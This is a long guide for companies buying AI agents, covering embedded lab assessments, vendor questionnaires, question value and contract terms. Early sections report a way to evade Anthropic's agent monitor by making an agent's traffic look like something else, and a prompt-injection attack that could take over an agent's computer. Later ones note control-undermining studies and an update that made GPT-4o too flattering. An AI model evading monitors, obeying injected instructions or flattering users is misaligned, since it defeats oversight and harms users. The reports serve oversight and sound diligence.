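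Outside experts have usually tested a lab's model through the same kind of access that customers have. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the finished model and a version without its safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

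Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and miss too much. Some of the worst failures could happen while a lab is using a model internally, and many risks depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo is an assessor and stands to gain from deeper access, but the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, supports its argument.

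In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) compares the practice with bank supervision and nuclear inspections, and describes two early examples.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. For instance, changing a single software setting could make an agent's traffic look like something else, so that the monitor would be much less likely to examine it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a test through the ordinary connection would probably have missed it.

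METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled the records and could request more records, but they couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

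Charnock and colleagues regard both as limited first attempts. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A lab should be able to redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators should be able to take serious concerns to the lab's board.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements compared

Both labs have since announced programmes of their own, Anthropic on October 15 and OpenAI on November 16.

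| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Scope | Broad risk assessments by METR | A separate agreed topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
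| Publication | No veto over METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish their own findings; OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives more prominence to Anthropic's power to remove sensitive details.

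In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

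Even so, the access revealed information missing from the public documents. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

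OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a topic for each. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

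Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will report its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will therefore have a source of information that doesn't depend on the executives it oversees.

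Conversations with staff are the most disputed point. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In September it had promised "employee-like access", which the published terms don't yet provide.

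OpenAI had also said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's managers had ignored a warning.

### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

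Gyges is right about the authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The ties are also a reason for caution, but METR's record suggests that they haven't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. METR also has other funding. It reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and buyers concerned about its independence can look up the donors.

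Assessors also bring a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents this year, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that it is safer for assessors to work on a lab's premises and equipment than to have remote access. A customer with confidential data could still ask the lab whether assessors can see customers' prompts.

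Buyers can compare the terms of different assessments using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce has promised to document how its evaluation conditions compare with the standard. If an assessor doesn't say what it asked for and what the lab refused, the buyer can't tell whether a clean report means that the system is safe or that the lab limited what the assessor could examine.

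### What this means for an office agent

OpenAI says its first assessments concern models in training and internal use. METR's work at Anthropic has also focused on internal agents and automated research. An insurer can learn from these reports whether a lab's public claims match its private evidence, but not how often a claims agent will pay the wrong person.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger that agents inside AI companies could escape control. It is useful mainly to buyers of agents that run on Google's or Meta's models, because both companies took part along with Anthropic and OpenAI.

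Government testers come closer to what buyers need. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT agent and found two security flaws. An attacker could have combined them with a prompt injection to take over the agent's computer and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, but any buyer whose agent operates a browser should ask whether an outsider has tried a similar attack on it.

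### Illinois' yearly audits

From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Its requirements include publishing a safety framework that explains how the lab uses outsiders to assess both catastrophic risks and its protections against them.

Under the Illinois law, the lab will choose and pay the auditor, as with a SOC 2 report. The audit should be most useful where a lab has made specific promises, because an auditor can check whether a required test took place before a release. It will be less useful where the framework leaves a decision to the lab's judgement. A lab could also comply fully with a weak framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to test customers' agents. Until the first audits arrive, a vendor can cite the law only as a future duty.

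### How much each kind of evidence should count

The ranking below puts evidence about the buyer's own agent and data first, and then favours examiners who saw information that the public can't.

| Rank | Evidence | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside test of the agent, with its methods and failures | The agent's permissions, or whether to buy it |
| 2 | A SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers the agent | Which data the agent may handle |
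| 3 | An ISO 27001 certificate with the right scope | The same, but with less detail to rely on |
| 4 | An embedded assessment of the lab | How far to trust the lab's statements; the choice between similar agents |
| 5 | An Illinois audit, from 2028 | Confidence that the lab keeps its published promises |
| 6 | The AI Safety Index | Which questions to ask the lab |
| 7 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Very little, unless the vendor also shares its risk assessment of the agent |
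| 8 | The Foundation Model Transparency Index | Where to look for documents |

Some of these positions are debatable. Embedded assessors know far more about a lab than an ISO 27001 auditor does, and a company choosing a lab for the next ten years might reasonably put their reports second. They are fourth because most buyers are deciding about one agent, and those buyers are more likely to be harmed by a leak of customer data than by a model undermining its developer. The AI Safety Index is above ISO/IEC 42001 because readers can inspect the evidence for each grade, while the certificate shows only that the company passed.

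Bad news should count for more than good news at every rank. Vendors choose which documents to show, so a buyer would expect a clean certificate from a careful vendor and from many careless ones. A failed control in a SOC 2 report is more informative. If the auditor found that former employees kept their logins for weeks, the insurer should require proof that the vendor has fixed this before giving the agent any medical records.

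Outside evidence can also save work. If a recent SOC 2 report covers the agent, the insurer can shorten its security questionnaire and use the time saved to run test invoices through it. A failure in those tests should outweigh any certificate the vendor has.

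## Choosing the questions worth asking

A buyer can't learn from testing whether a vendor plans to change the agent's model next month, or how long a lab keeps the prompts its systems have flagged. Certificates rarely cover such points either, so the buyer has to ask. Many companies send vendors a standard questionnaire with hundreds of questions and then have no time to check the answers. A dozen well-chosen questions are usually more useful.

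### Four tests for a question

Suppose a company that manages 6,000 flats wants an agent to read tenants' emails and order repairs of up to $500 each without approval. The company can apply four tests to each possible question for the vendor.

A question helps a buyer choose between vendors only if their answers differ. Nearly every vendor will say it takes security seriously, but vendors differ much more in whether customers can export a record of everything the agent did.

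The company also has to be able to check the answer. The best evidence is something the vendor had before anyone asked, such as the notice it sent customers when it last changed the model. A paragraph the vendor writes for the questionnaire is much weaker evidence.

The question should concern a loss this particular agent could cause. The property company might pay for repairs nobody needs, or the agent might tell a stranger when a tenant will be away. A question about hiring bias would be essential for a recruitment agent but is irrelevant to one that handles repairs.

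Finally, a question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the company does. Before sending it, the company should write down how it would respond to a bad answer, such as by lowering the $500 limit, keeping tenants' phone numbers away from the agent or choosing another vendor.

A regulated buyer may have to ask some questions that fail these tests, because its regulator expects a written answer. The buyer can put those questions on a separate form and save its engineers' time for the others.

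### Twelve questions put through the tests

For an agent that can spend money and reads messages from outsiders, the first nine questions below pass all four tests and the last three fail.

| Question | Who can answer | Evidence to request | Good answer | Bad answer | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which dated model version runs our agent, and whom do you tell before it changes? | Vendor | A log entry from last week; the latest change notice | A dated version, and enough notice to retest | "Always the newest model" | How much the agent may spend without approval |
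| How often do hidden instructions mislead the agent as you ship it? | Vendor | The test report, with the tools, safeguards and number of attempts | Results for an agent with the same tools, including failures | A figure for the model alone | Whether the agent may act unattended on outsiders' messages |
| Who detected your last incident, and how long after it began? | Vendor and lab, each for its own incidents | A dated timeline | Its own monitoring, within days | A customer, after weeks; or "no incidents" from a company that hasn't looked | How many of the agent's actions the buyer checks |
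| How long do you keep our data with this model and these features? | Vendor for its copy; only the lab for the lab's copy | The retention terms for the exact model | A period for each feature | "We avoid storing data wherever possible" | Which data the agent may read |
| Can we export a log of every action? | Vendor | An export from the trial | Every tool call, with the model that made it | Conversations only | Whether the agent may make payments |
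| How do we stop the agent, and what can we reverse? | Vendor | A live demonstration | One employee can stop it within a minute; the vendor lists what nobody can undo | "Contact support" | Which actions need approval |
| Which of the lab's safeguards does your agent lack? | Vendor | The agent's approval rules and filter settings | A list, with the vendor's substitutes | "The lab takes care of safety" | How far to rely on the system card |
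| Did you change the model after its final safety tests? | Lab only | A description of the changes | No, or small changes that the lab describes | Changes without a description | How much of the lab's testing to repeat |
| What is the earliest date on which you might retire this model? | Lab only | The lab's retirement page | A date at least a year away | No date and short notice | Whether to build on this model |
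| Do you log all model versions? | Vendor | A policy document | "Yes" | Vendors rarely say no | None |
| Does a person oversee the agent? | Vendor | A policy document | "Yes" | Vendors rarely say no | None |
| Do you have responsible-AI principles? | Vendor and lab | A link | "Yes" | Suppliers rarely say no | None |

Buyers can improve some weak questions by making them more specific. ProcessUnity (2026), which sells software for managing supplier risk, added an AI section to its list of controls in March. One question is whether the vendor has a process for logging all model versions and documenting the changes. A vendor could truthfully answer yes and still move every customer to a new model overnight without telling them. The property company would learn more by picking a repair that the agent ordered during the trial and asking which model version ordered it.

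Similarly, the company could replace the question about human oversight with a request to see the approval screen and the number of approvals each employee handled last Tuesday. The question about principles is not worth asking. A buyer can check that the principles exist, but nearly all large suppliers have some, and the buyer can't use them to predict what the agent will do with a tenant's email.

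When the vendor demonstrates stopping the agent, the company could queue 20 dummy repair orders, ask the vendor to stop the agent after the fifth, and count how many go out. Some agents may stop accepting new work but finish everything already in the queue. The company should then try to cancel the orders that went out, since a plumber who is already on the way will probably charge for the visit.

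Most of these questions are for the vendor, which has a reason to answer because it wants the sale. For the others, the buyer can read the lab's public documents and ask the vendor to put any remaining questions to the lab, since the vendor is the lab's customer and may have an account manager there. "We don't know, but we have asked" is a respectable reply and better than a guess. The buyer should still set a deadline, and treat silence as a bad answer when deciding what the agent may do.

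Buyers can also save work by starting with the decisive question that takes the least work to answer. If the vendor can't export a log of the agent's actions, the property company may decide that the agent can only draft repair orders for an employee to send. The company then has much less reason to spend a week on the vendor's attack tests.

### What one question is worth

A question is worth asking if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of asking it plus the cost of acting on misleading answers. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information, and a buyer can estimate it with simple arithmetic.

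Suppose one supplier in ten is bad, and choosing a bad one costs the property company an extra $400,000, the equivalent of ten unnecessary $200 callouts a day for 200 working days. Asking a question and examining the evidence costs $3,000, which pays for a week of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. This check identifies 70% of bad suppliers but also wrongly flags 20% of good ones, and each false alarm causes a project delay that costs $15,000.

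The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.7 × $400,000, or $28,000, and the expected cost of false alarms is 0.9 × 0.2 × $15,000, or $2,700. The company might instead spend the same $3,000 on collecting and filing yes-or-no answers, which catch only 5% of bad suppliers but never raise a false alarm.

| | With evidence | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses avoided | $28,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $2,700 | $0 |
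| Cost of asking | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Net result | Gain of $22,300 | Loss of $1,000 |

In practice, a yes-or-no question often costs less than $3,000 to ask. If it cost $200, the net gain would be $1,800, so a quick question can be worth adding to an email. The danger is that someone will treat "yes" as evidence, when in this example it lowers the chance that the supplier is bad only from 10% to about 9.5%. If the company skips a test because of that answer, it will probably lose more than the question saved.

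A good answer backed by evidence lowers the chance of a bad supplier to 4%, while a bad answer raises it to only 28%, because good suppliers are so much more common. Out of 1,000 suppliers, 250 would give a bad answer, and 180 of those would be good suppliers. A bad answer is therefore a reason to investigate further, but usually not to reject the supplier immediately.

These figures are invented, so the company should check how changing them affects the result. With the other figures fixed, the evidence-based question pays for itself as long as more than about one supplier in 47 is bad. It does not pay for itself if a bad supplier would cost the company less than about $81,000, as is likely when the agent can only search public websites.

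By the same arithmetic, the list should be short. If a supplier passes the first question, a second about the same weakness, with the same accuracy and cost, would gain only $5,320. A third would lose about $1,600, because so few bad suppliers would be left to catch. Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that a misleading first answer doesn't make a misleading second one more likely. A question about a different loss doesn't have this problem, so a buyer should cover logs, data and model changes before asking about any of them twice.

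The calculation also assumes that the company acts on what it learns. If managers still buy from four out of five of the bad suppliers that reviewers catch, the expected saving falls from $28,000 to $5,600, and asking the question loses the company $100.

### What the standard questionnaires cover

Standard questionnaires cover ordinary security well and save vendors from answering the same questions in a different form for every customer, but they are less suited to agents.

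The best known is the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation. The software company OneTrust now owns Shared Assessments, which says in *Preserving Trust* (2026) that it operates independently. *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 areas of risk, including AI, and a price of $7,000 a year for the online version. A company with hundreds of suppliers may find that reasonable, but a buyer assessing a single agent could get two of the property company's evidence-based questions answered for $6,000.

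Buyers can choose between shorter and longer versions of the SIG. Shared Assessments' *Which SIG To Use* (2023) recommends SIG Core for suppliers that handle highly sensitive data or provide critical services. SIG Core has 810 questions, according to Mitratech's *The Standard Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire Explained*, though the number varies between editions. Checking all the answers at five minutes each would take 67.5 hours. A buyer can also build a custom SIG from selected areas, which is more sensible for an agent whose vendor already has a good SOC 2 report.

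Shared Assessments added references to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, to the 2026 edition of its SIG questionnaire (*Coming Soon*, 2025). These give buyers consistent questions about how a vendor governs its AI, but they don't cover whether an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* describes a more useful set of new questions about the other companies a vendor depends on, which could help buyers identify the lab. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* (2025) explains that buyers using its supplier-risk software may receive a SIG spreadsheet the vendor has already filled in. Those buyers should check when the answers were written and whether they cover the agent.

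The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has a questionnaire specifically for AI. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) came out in June, and anyone can download it without an account. A company can use it to assess itself or a vendor, according to the alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025).

Cloud Security Alliance (2010) described the AI-CAIQ's predecessor for cloud services as a set of yes-or-no questions. One sample question in the AI version, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", is still yes-or-no, but the AI version also has a section where the vendor justifies its answers and supplies evidence. A buyer who receives a completed AI-CAIQ should read that section first, because if it is empty, the buyer can learn very little from the rest.

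Banks and other financial companies can use the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), a stand-alone workbook from FS-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about cyber threats. The buyer first rates its planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as confidential data and the effect of an outage. The highest rating determines how many questions the buyer asks the vendor. This is a good design because one serious risk is enough to trigger the full review.

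The default settings are less suitable for agents. Questions about data retention, change management and logs appear only at Level 3, but a company that puts confidential data into prompts may need only Level 2. It could then finish its review without asking how long the vendor keeps that data. The workbook lets users move questions between levels, so agent buyers should move these three topics to Level 1. FS-ISAC also leaves the final risk rating to the buyer.

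Questionnaires can also give the most space to whatever is easiest to document. *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3*, from the UK government's CDDO, has 25 questions on legal and regulatory compliance and four on human control. A government department has good reasons to care about the law, but a company that copied the list would also ask far more about compliance than about whether anyone can control the system.

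The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing lists of security controls for different kinds of AI, which may eventually give buyers a better starting point. One volume will cover agents, but it was still being planned in May, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026).

### How far to trust a supplier's answers

Buyers have little faith in vendors' answers to questionnaires. In RiskRecon's *State of 3rd Party Risk 2020* (2020), a survey of people who manage supplier risk, only 34% said they believed vendors' responses, and 14% were confident that vendors' security met their requirements. Yet 81% said that when they found problems, they rarely required vendors to fix them. RiskRecon sells security ratings, an alternative to questionnaires, so it had an interest in the result. The survey also measured opinions, not how often vendors' answers are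 wrong.

Lack of time partly explains this. The typical programme in the survey had one employee for every 50 vendors. If all 50 completed SIG Core, spending five minutes on each answer would take that employee almost two years.

Even honest answers to a security questionnaire can mislead a buyer. The Cloud Security Alliance promotes these questionnaires, but its *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) points out that an answer describes a single moment and may be out of date before the customer starts using the product. This is particularly likely with an agent, because the model can change between the answer and the launch.

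The person who answers a buyer's questionnaire may not know the answers, either. Forrester's *The Third-Party Risk Questionnaire Equation Doesn’t Add Up* says that a vendor's sales, procurement or legal staff sometimes control the response and mainly want to finish it. *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* (ramimac) complains that companies now use language models to write, answer and assess questionnaires. A buyer can avoid much of this by asking for a half-hour call in which an engineer who works on the agent shares a screen and shows the logs.

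US defence contracting offers better evidence of what happens when somebody checks suppliers' claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* explains that contractors handling sensitive government information score themselves against 110 security controls. An audit by DoD OIG (2022), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that four contractors had not disabled accounts after long periods of inactivity, two had not encrypted workstation hard drives and one had no incident response plan. The auditors blamed contracting officers for not verifying that contractors met the requirements. From 2018 to 2023, the DoD OIG published five audit reports on contractors' inconsistent use of the required controls.

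The department then started a certification programme meant to add independent assessments, but suspended that part in July 2026 because of the cost to companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). In the following days, Kiteworks, which sells compliance software, surveyed 273 contractors. It found that 96% were confident their own scores would withstand a review, but only 60% said they had a current score on file (SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* (2026)). In a different survey described by Cybersecurity Dive, the share of contractors with high confidence in their own assessments fell from 89% in 2025 to 65% in 2026.

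Nearly all the contractors who had already been through an independent assessment had hired outside help to prepare, but only 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, MeriTalk reports. The threat of legal action doesn't seem to solve the problem, even though 84% of contractors in the Kiteworks survey worried that an inaccurate score could make them liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money.

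None of this evidence measures the accuracy of AI vendors' answers. But an agent's behaviour is harder to audit than a contractor's password rules, so if companies misjudge whether they have disabled old accounts, a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor can judge how well its agent resists attacks. The suspension also shows that verification can cost more than people will pay, which is another reason to check a few answers properly.

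### What labs answered when a nonprofit asked

The Future of Life Institute's survey for its AI Safety Index lets buyers compare how labs respond to the same questions. On April 20, 2026, the institute sent nine companies 34 questions, almost half of them about whistleblower protection. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, even though the institute would publish their failure to reply. A property company that writes to a lab privately has even less leverage, so it can expect to get no reply fairly often.

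Z.ai said it had not commissioned independent organisations to test its latest model for dangerous abilities before release, and the other four companies said they had. The question defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. In a follow-up answer, Google DeepMind said that it pays its outside testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. OpenAI had named several testers, but it listed only METR and the US and UK government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Payment is often reasonable, because testing takes time, but a buyer who stopped at the first answer would have missed these differences between companies that all said yes.

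Another question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had changed the model and documented every change, but then explained that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model card summary did not mention. The explanation contradicts the option it chose and is more informative. The answer printed under OpenAI's name repeats Google DeepMind's text, including the reference to 3.1 Pro, apparently by mistake, so a customer of OpenAI would have to ask again.

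The replies on emergencies show that a fully ticked form can mislead. The Future of Life Institute listed five measures, including a tested ability to return every user to an earlier model within 12 hours. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI ticked none, but described its procedures and said it had reversed a release in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic supplied links to its policies. Z.ai would easily score highest on a count of ticks, but OpenAI's reply is the easiest to check because it names an event that the company has written about publicly. The reply doesn't establish how quickly OpenAI could reverse a release today, so a buyer could sensibly ask about that.

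Labs sometimes give unflattering answers too. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if a model exceeded the level of risk it considers acceptable, even if it never released the model. That admission makes its other answers somewhat more credible, although the institute did not verify any of them.

The institute told companies not to include confidential information in their survey answers, so a large customer with a confidentiality agreement may get fuller answers than the institute did. The customer will also need to ask different questions, because none of the survey's 34 is about hidden instructions, how long labs keep customers' data or how much notice customers get before a model changes. The property company should look for these answers first in the lab's system card, retention terms and retirement page, and send the lab only the questions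 that remain. If the company is ready to launch and the lab still hasn't said how long it keeps flagged emails, the agent can work from a form that contains the flat number and the fault, but not the tenant's name or the dates when nobody will be home.

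## Turning answers into contract terms and later checks

A vendor's promise to give 30 days' notice of a new model may be unenforceable if it appears only in a questionnaire. Software contracts usually contain an integration clause, which makes the written contract the whole agreement and cancels earlier promises. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have one. A buyer who could prove that the vendor lied might still have a claim, but pursuing it would require lawyers and take months. Attaching the vendor's answers to the contract before signing is much easier.

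The buyer can instead run a control itself. If the property company wants no repair to cost more than $500, it can set that limit in its own payment system, where it works even if the vendor breaks its promise or goes bankrupt. A contract mostly helps after a loss. Each important answer needs a clause, a control or both, and the buyer should treat an answer backed by neither as unknown.

### What the standard terms give

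Most buyers sign with a vendor rather than a lab, but the lab's terms still affect them because a vendor will hesitate to promise more than the lab promises it. The defaults below come from the labs' published terms. For OpenAI, these include the May 2025 version of its services agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, shows that the January 2026 version keeps the same liability cap and right to leave. OpenAI (2025) covers personal data in a separate addendum.

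| Clause | Published default | What to ask the vendor for |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | OpenAI: "without undue delay", for breaches of personal data | 24 hours, for any unauthorised action by the agent |
| Model changes | OpenAI: notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do | 30 days before any change of model version |
| Data retention | OpenAI: deletion within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions. Google Cloud: no storage of prompts outside the customer's account for longer than the answer takes, with exceptions for some search and map features | A period for each feature, and notice before it gets longer |
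| Log access | OpenAI: enterprise administrators "may be able to" see logs. Anthropic: nothing in the main terms | An export of every action |
| Documented behaviour | OpenAI: the service will match its documentation. Anthropic: no such warranty | A warranty based on the buyer's own acceptance test |
| Liability cap | OpenAI and Anthropic: the fees paid in the previous 12 months | A higher cap for wrong payments and leaked data |
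| Audit | OpenAI: one audit a year of how it handles personal data, at the customer's expense | The vendor's attack tests, and permission to run more |
| Exit | Anthropic: the customer can leave at any time. OpenAI: the customer can leave after a material reduction in the service | A refund of prepaid fees if the agent fails a retest |

A notice clause should cover what the lab tells the vendor as well as what the vendor discovers. Otherwise, a vendor could receive a warning from the lab and have no duty to notify its customers until its own staff confirmed the problem.

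The default duty to give notice of model changes is weaker than it looks because it applies only when the service gets worse. HubSpot described its move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as an improvement, so that change would not have required notice. The buyer should require notice whenever the model's version number changes, so the parties can't dispute whether the duty applies.

A customer using OpenAI's exit right must also say that it is leaving within five business days of the notice. If the contract ends for any reason other than "termination by Customer for cause", the unpaid part of any minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately. The agreement does not make clear whether leaving over a reduced service counts as "for cause", so a customer planning to commit $300,000 should settle this before signing.

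Buyers may also need permission to test. Google Cloud lets customers benchmark its services themselves but does not let them have a third party do it. A company that wants to hire a firm to test an agent on Google's platform should get written consent first.

A lab's online terms can override a negotiated term without anyone changing the contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, prevail if they conflict with the customer's agreement. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* work the same way, which is how Anthropic could override zero data retention for models such as Fable 5. A buyer that wins a concession should therefore also get a sentence in the contract stating that the concession prevails over any present or future online terms.

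### What larger customers have obtained

Companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, so most evidence about them is indirect. The *Service Specific Terms* mention "modified retention commitments", which shows that some customers have obtained them. OpenAI signs a separate addendum with customers that handle medical records. Anthropic has a version of its terms for customers that buy through Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government. This version takes effect with the first order rather than at first use of the service, but its opening clauses are almost the same as the standard ones.

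The best-documented concession is Anthropic's partial retreat on data retention. It and the other examples all concern data or procedure. There is no public example of a lab agreeing to pay for an agent's mistakes, so a buyer should not count on getting that term.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

The labs put responsibility for agents on the customer. OpenAI makes customers responsible for supervising their agents and for any actions or transactions the agents carry out. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer must raise the error with its bank or payment provider. Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does. Google promises to defend customers against copyright claims over "Generated Output", but it excludes an agent's actions from that category.

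A fair argument for this is that the buyer chooses the agent's permissions, and the lab can't know whether a $400 repair was necessary. But the buyer can't control whether the model follows its instructions. A reasonable compromise is to divide losses according to the limits the buyer has set. The vendor would pay if the property company's agent ordered a $700 repair despite a $500 limit, and the company would pay if the agent ordered an unnecessary repair for $300.

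Even then, the liability cap may leave little to collect. Suppose the company pays its vendor $5,000 a month and loses $400,000 to unnecessary callouts over a year. A cap of 12 months' fees limits the claim to $60,000, or 15% of the loss. If the fault appears after two months, the company can recover at most the $10,000 it has paid so far. A fixed minimum for the cap, such as $250,000, avoids this problem. The contract should also list wrong payments as direct losses, because standard terms exclude indirect losses and the two sides may disagree about which losses are indirect.

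Vendors have a good reason to resist higher caps. A vendor might pay a lab $500,000 a year and have 50 customers, each of which loses $100,000 when a new model misreads dates. The customers would lose $5 million in total, but the vendor could recover at most $500,000 from the lab. A small vendor that accepts unlimited liability might go bankrupt, so the buyer is better off with a cap the vendor could pay.

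The caps for unfinished features are much lower. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud limits its liability for previews to $25,000 or the normal cap, whichever is less, and advises customers not to process personal data with them. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

Customers that contract directly with a lab may also have uncapped liability to it. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must defend the lab against third parties' claims about the data the customer submits, and the limit on liability does not apply to this obligation. A company that feeds tenants' emails to Claude should confirm that it has the right to do so.

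### How much a warranty is worth

According to a widely repeated figure, 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product will match its documentation, compared with 42% of other software contracts. The figure appears to come from TermScout, a contract analysis company, and to have spread through a 2025 article on Stanford Law School's website. The percentages alone don't show how many contracts TermScout counted or whether they were standard forms or negotiated deals. They give buyers a reason to check for the clause, but are weak evidence of what a particular buyer can get.

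Vague documentation also weakens the clause. If the vendor's manual describes an agent that "helps teams resolve requests faster" and "may make mistakes", an agent that gets one repair in five wrong still matches that description. The vendor can usually also edit the manual.

A buyer can fix both problems by attaching a dated description of the agent to the contract, with a measurable standard such as no more than 12 errors on an agreed set of 1,000 cases and no payments above the limit. Vendors may object that the result depends on the customer's data and on a model they don't control. The buyer can answer this by asking for a modest remedy, since most buyers need a way out of a bad agent more than they need a lawsuit. If the agent fails the test, the vendor has 30 days to fix it before the buyer can leave with a refund.

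### What a small buyer can do

A small company may be able to negotiate with a vendor that has 200 customers and wants more. The buyer should ask for the one or two clauses that address its largest possible loss. For the property company, these are notice of model changes and an export of the agent's actions. A shorter contract term is often the easiest concession to get, and it makes the others less important.

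Buying through a reseller can help if the reseller has negotiated better terms or will provide support, but it can also weaken the buyer's position. Google Cloud customers who buy through a reseller receive refunds and credits for outages only from the reseller. If their data sits in the reseller's part of the system, Google's data protection addendum doesn't cover it. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud marketplaces that sell its models. The buyer should ask the reseller who holds the data, who provides support during an outage and whose liability cap applies.

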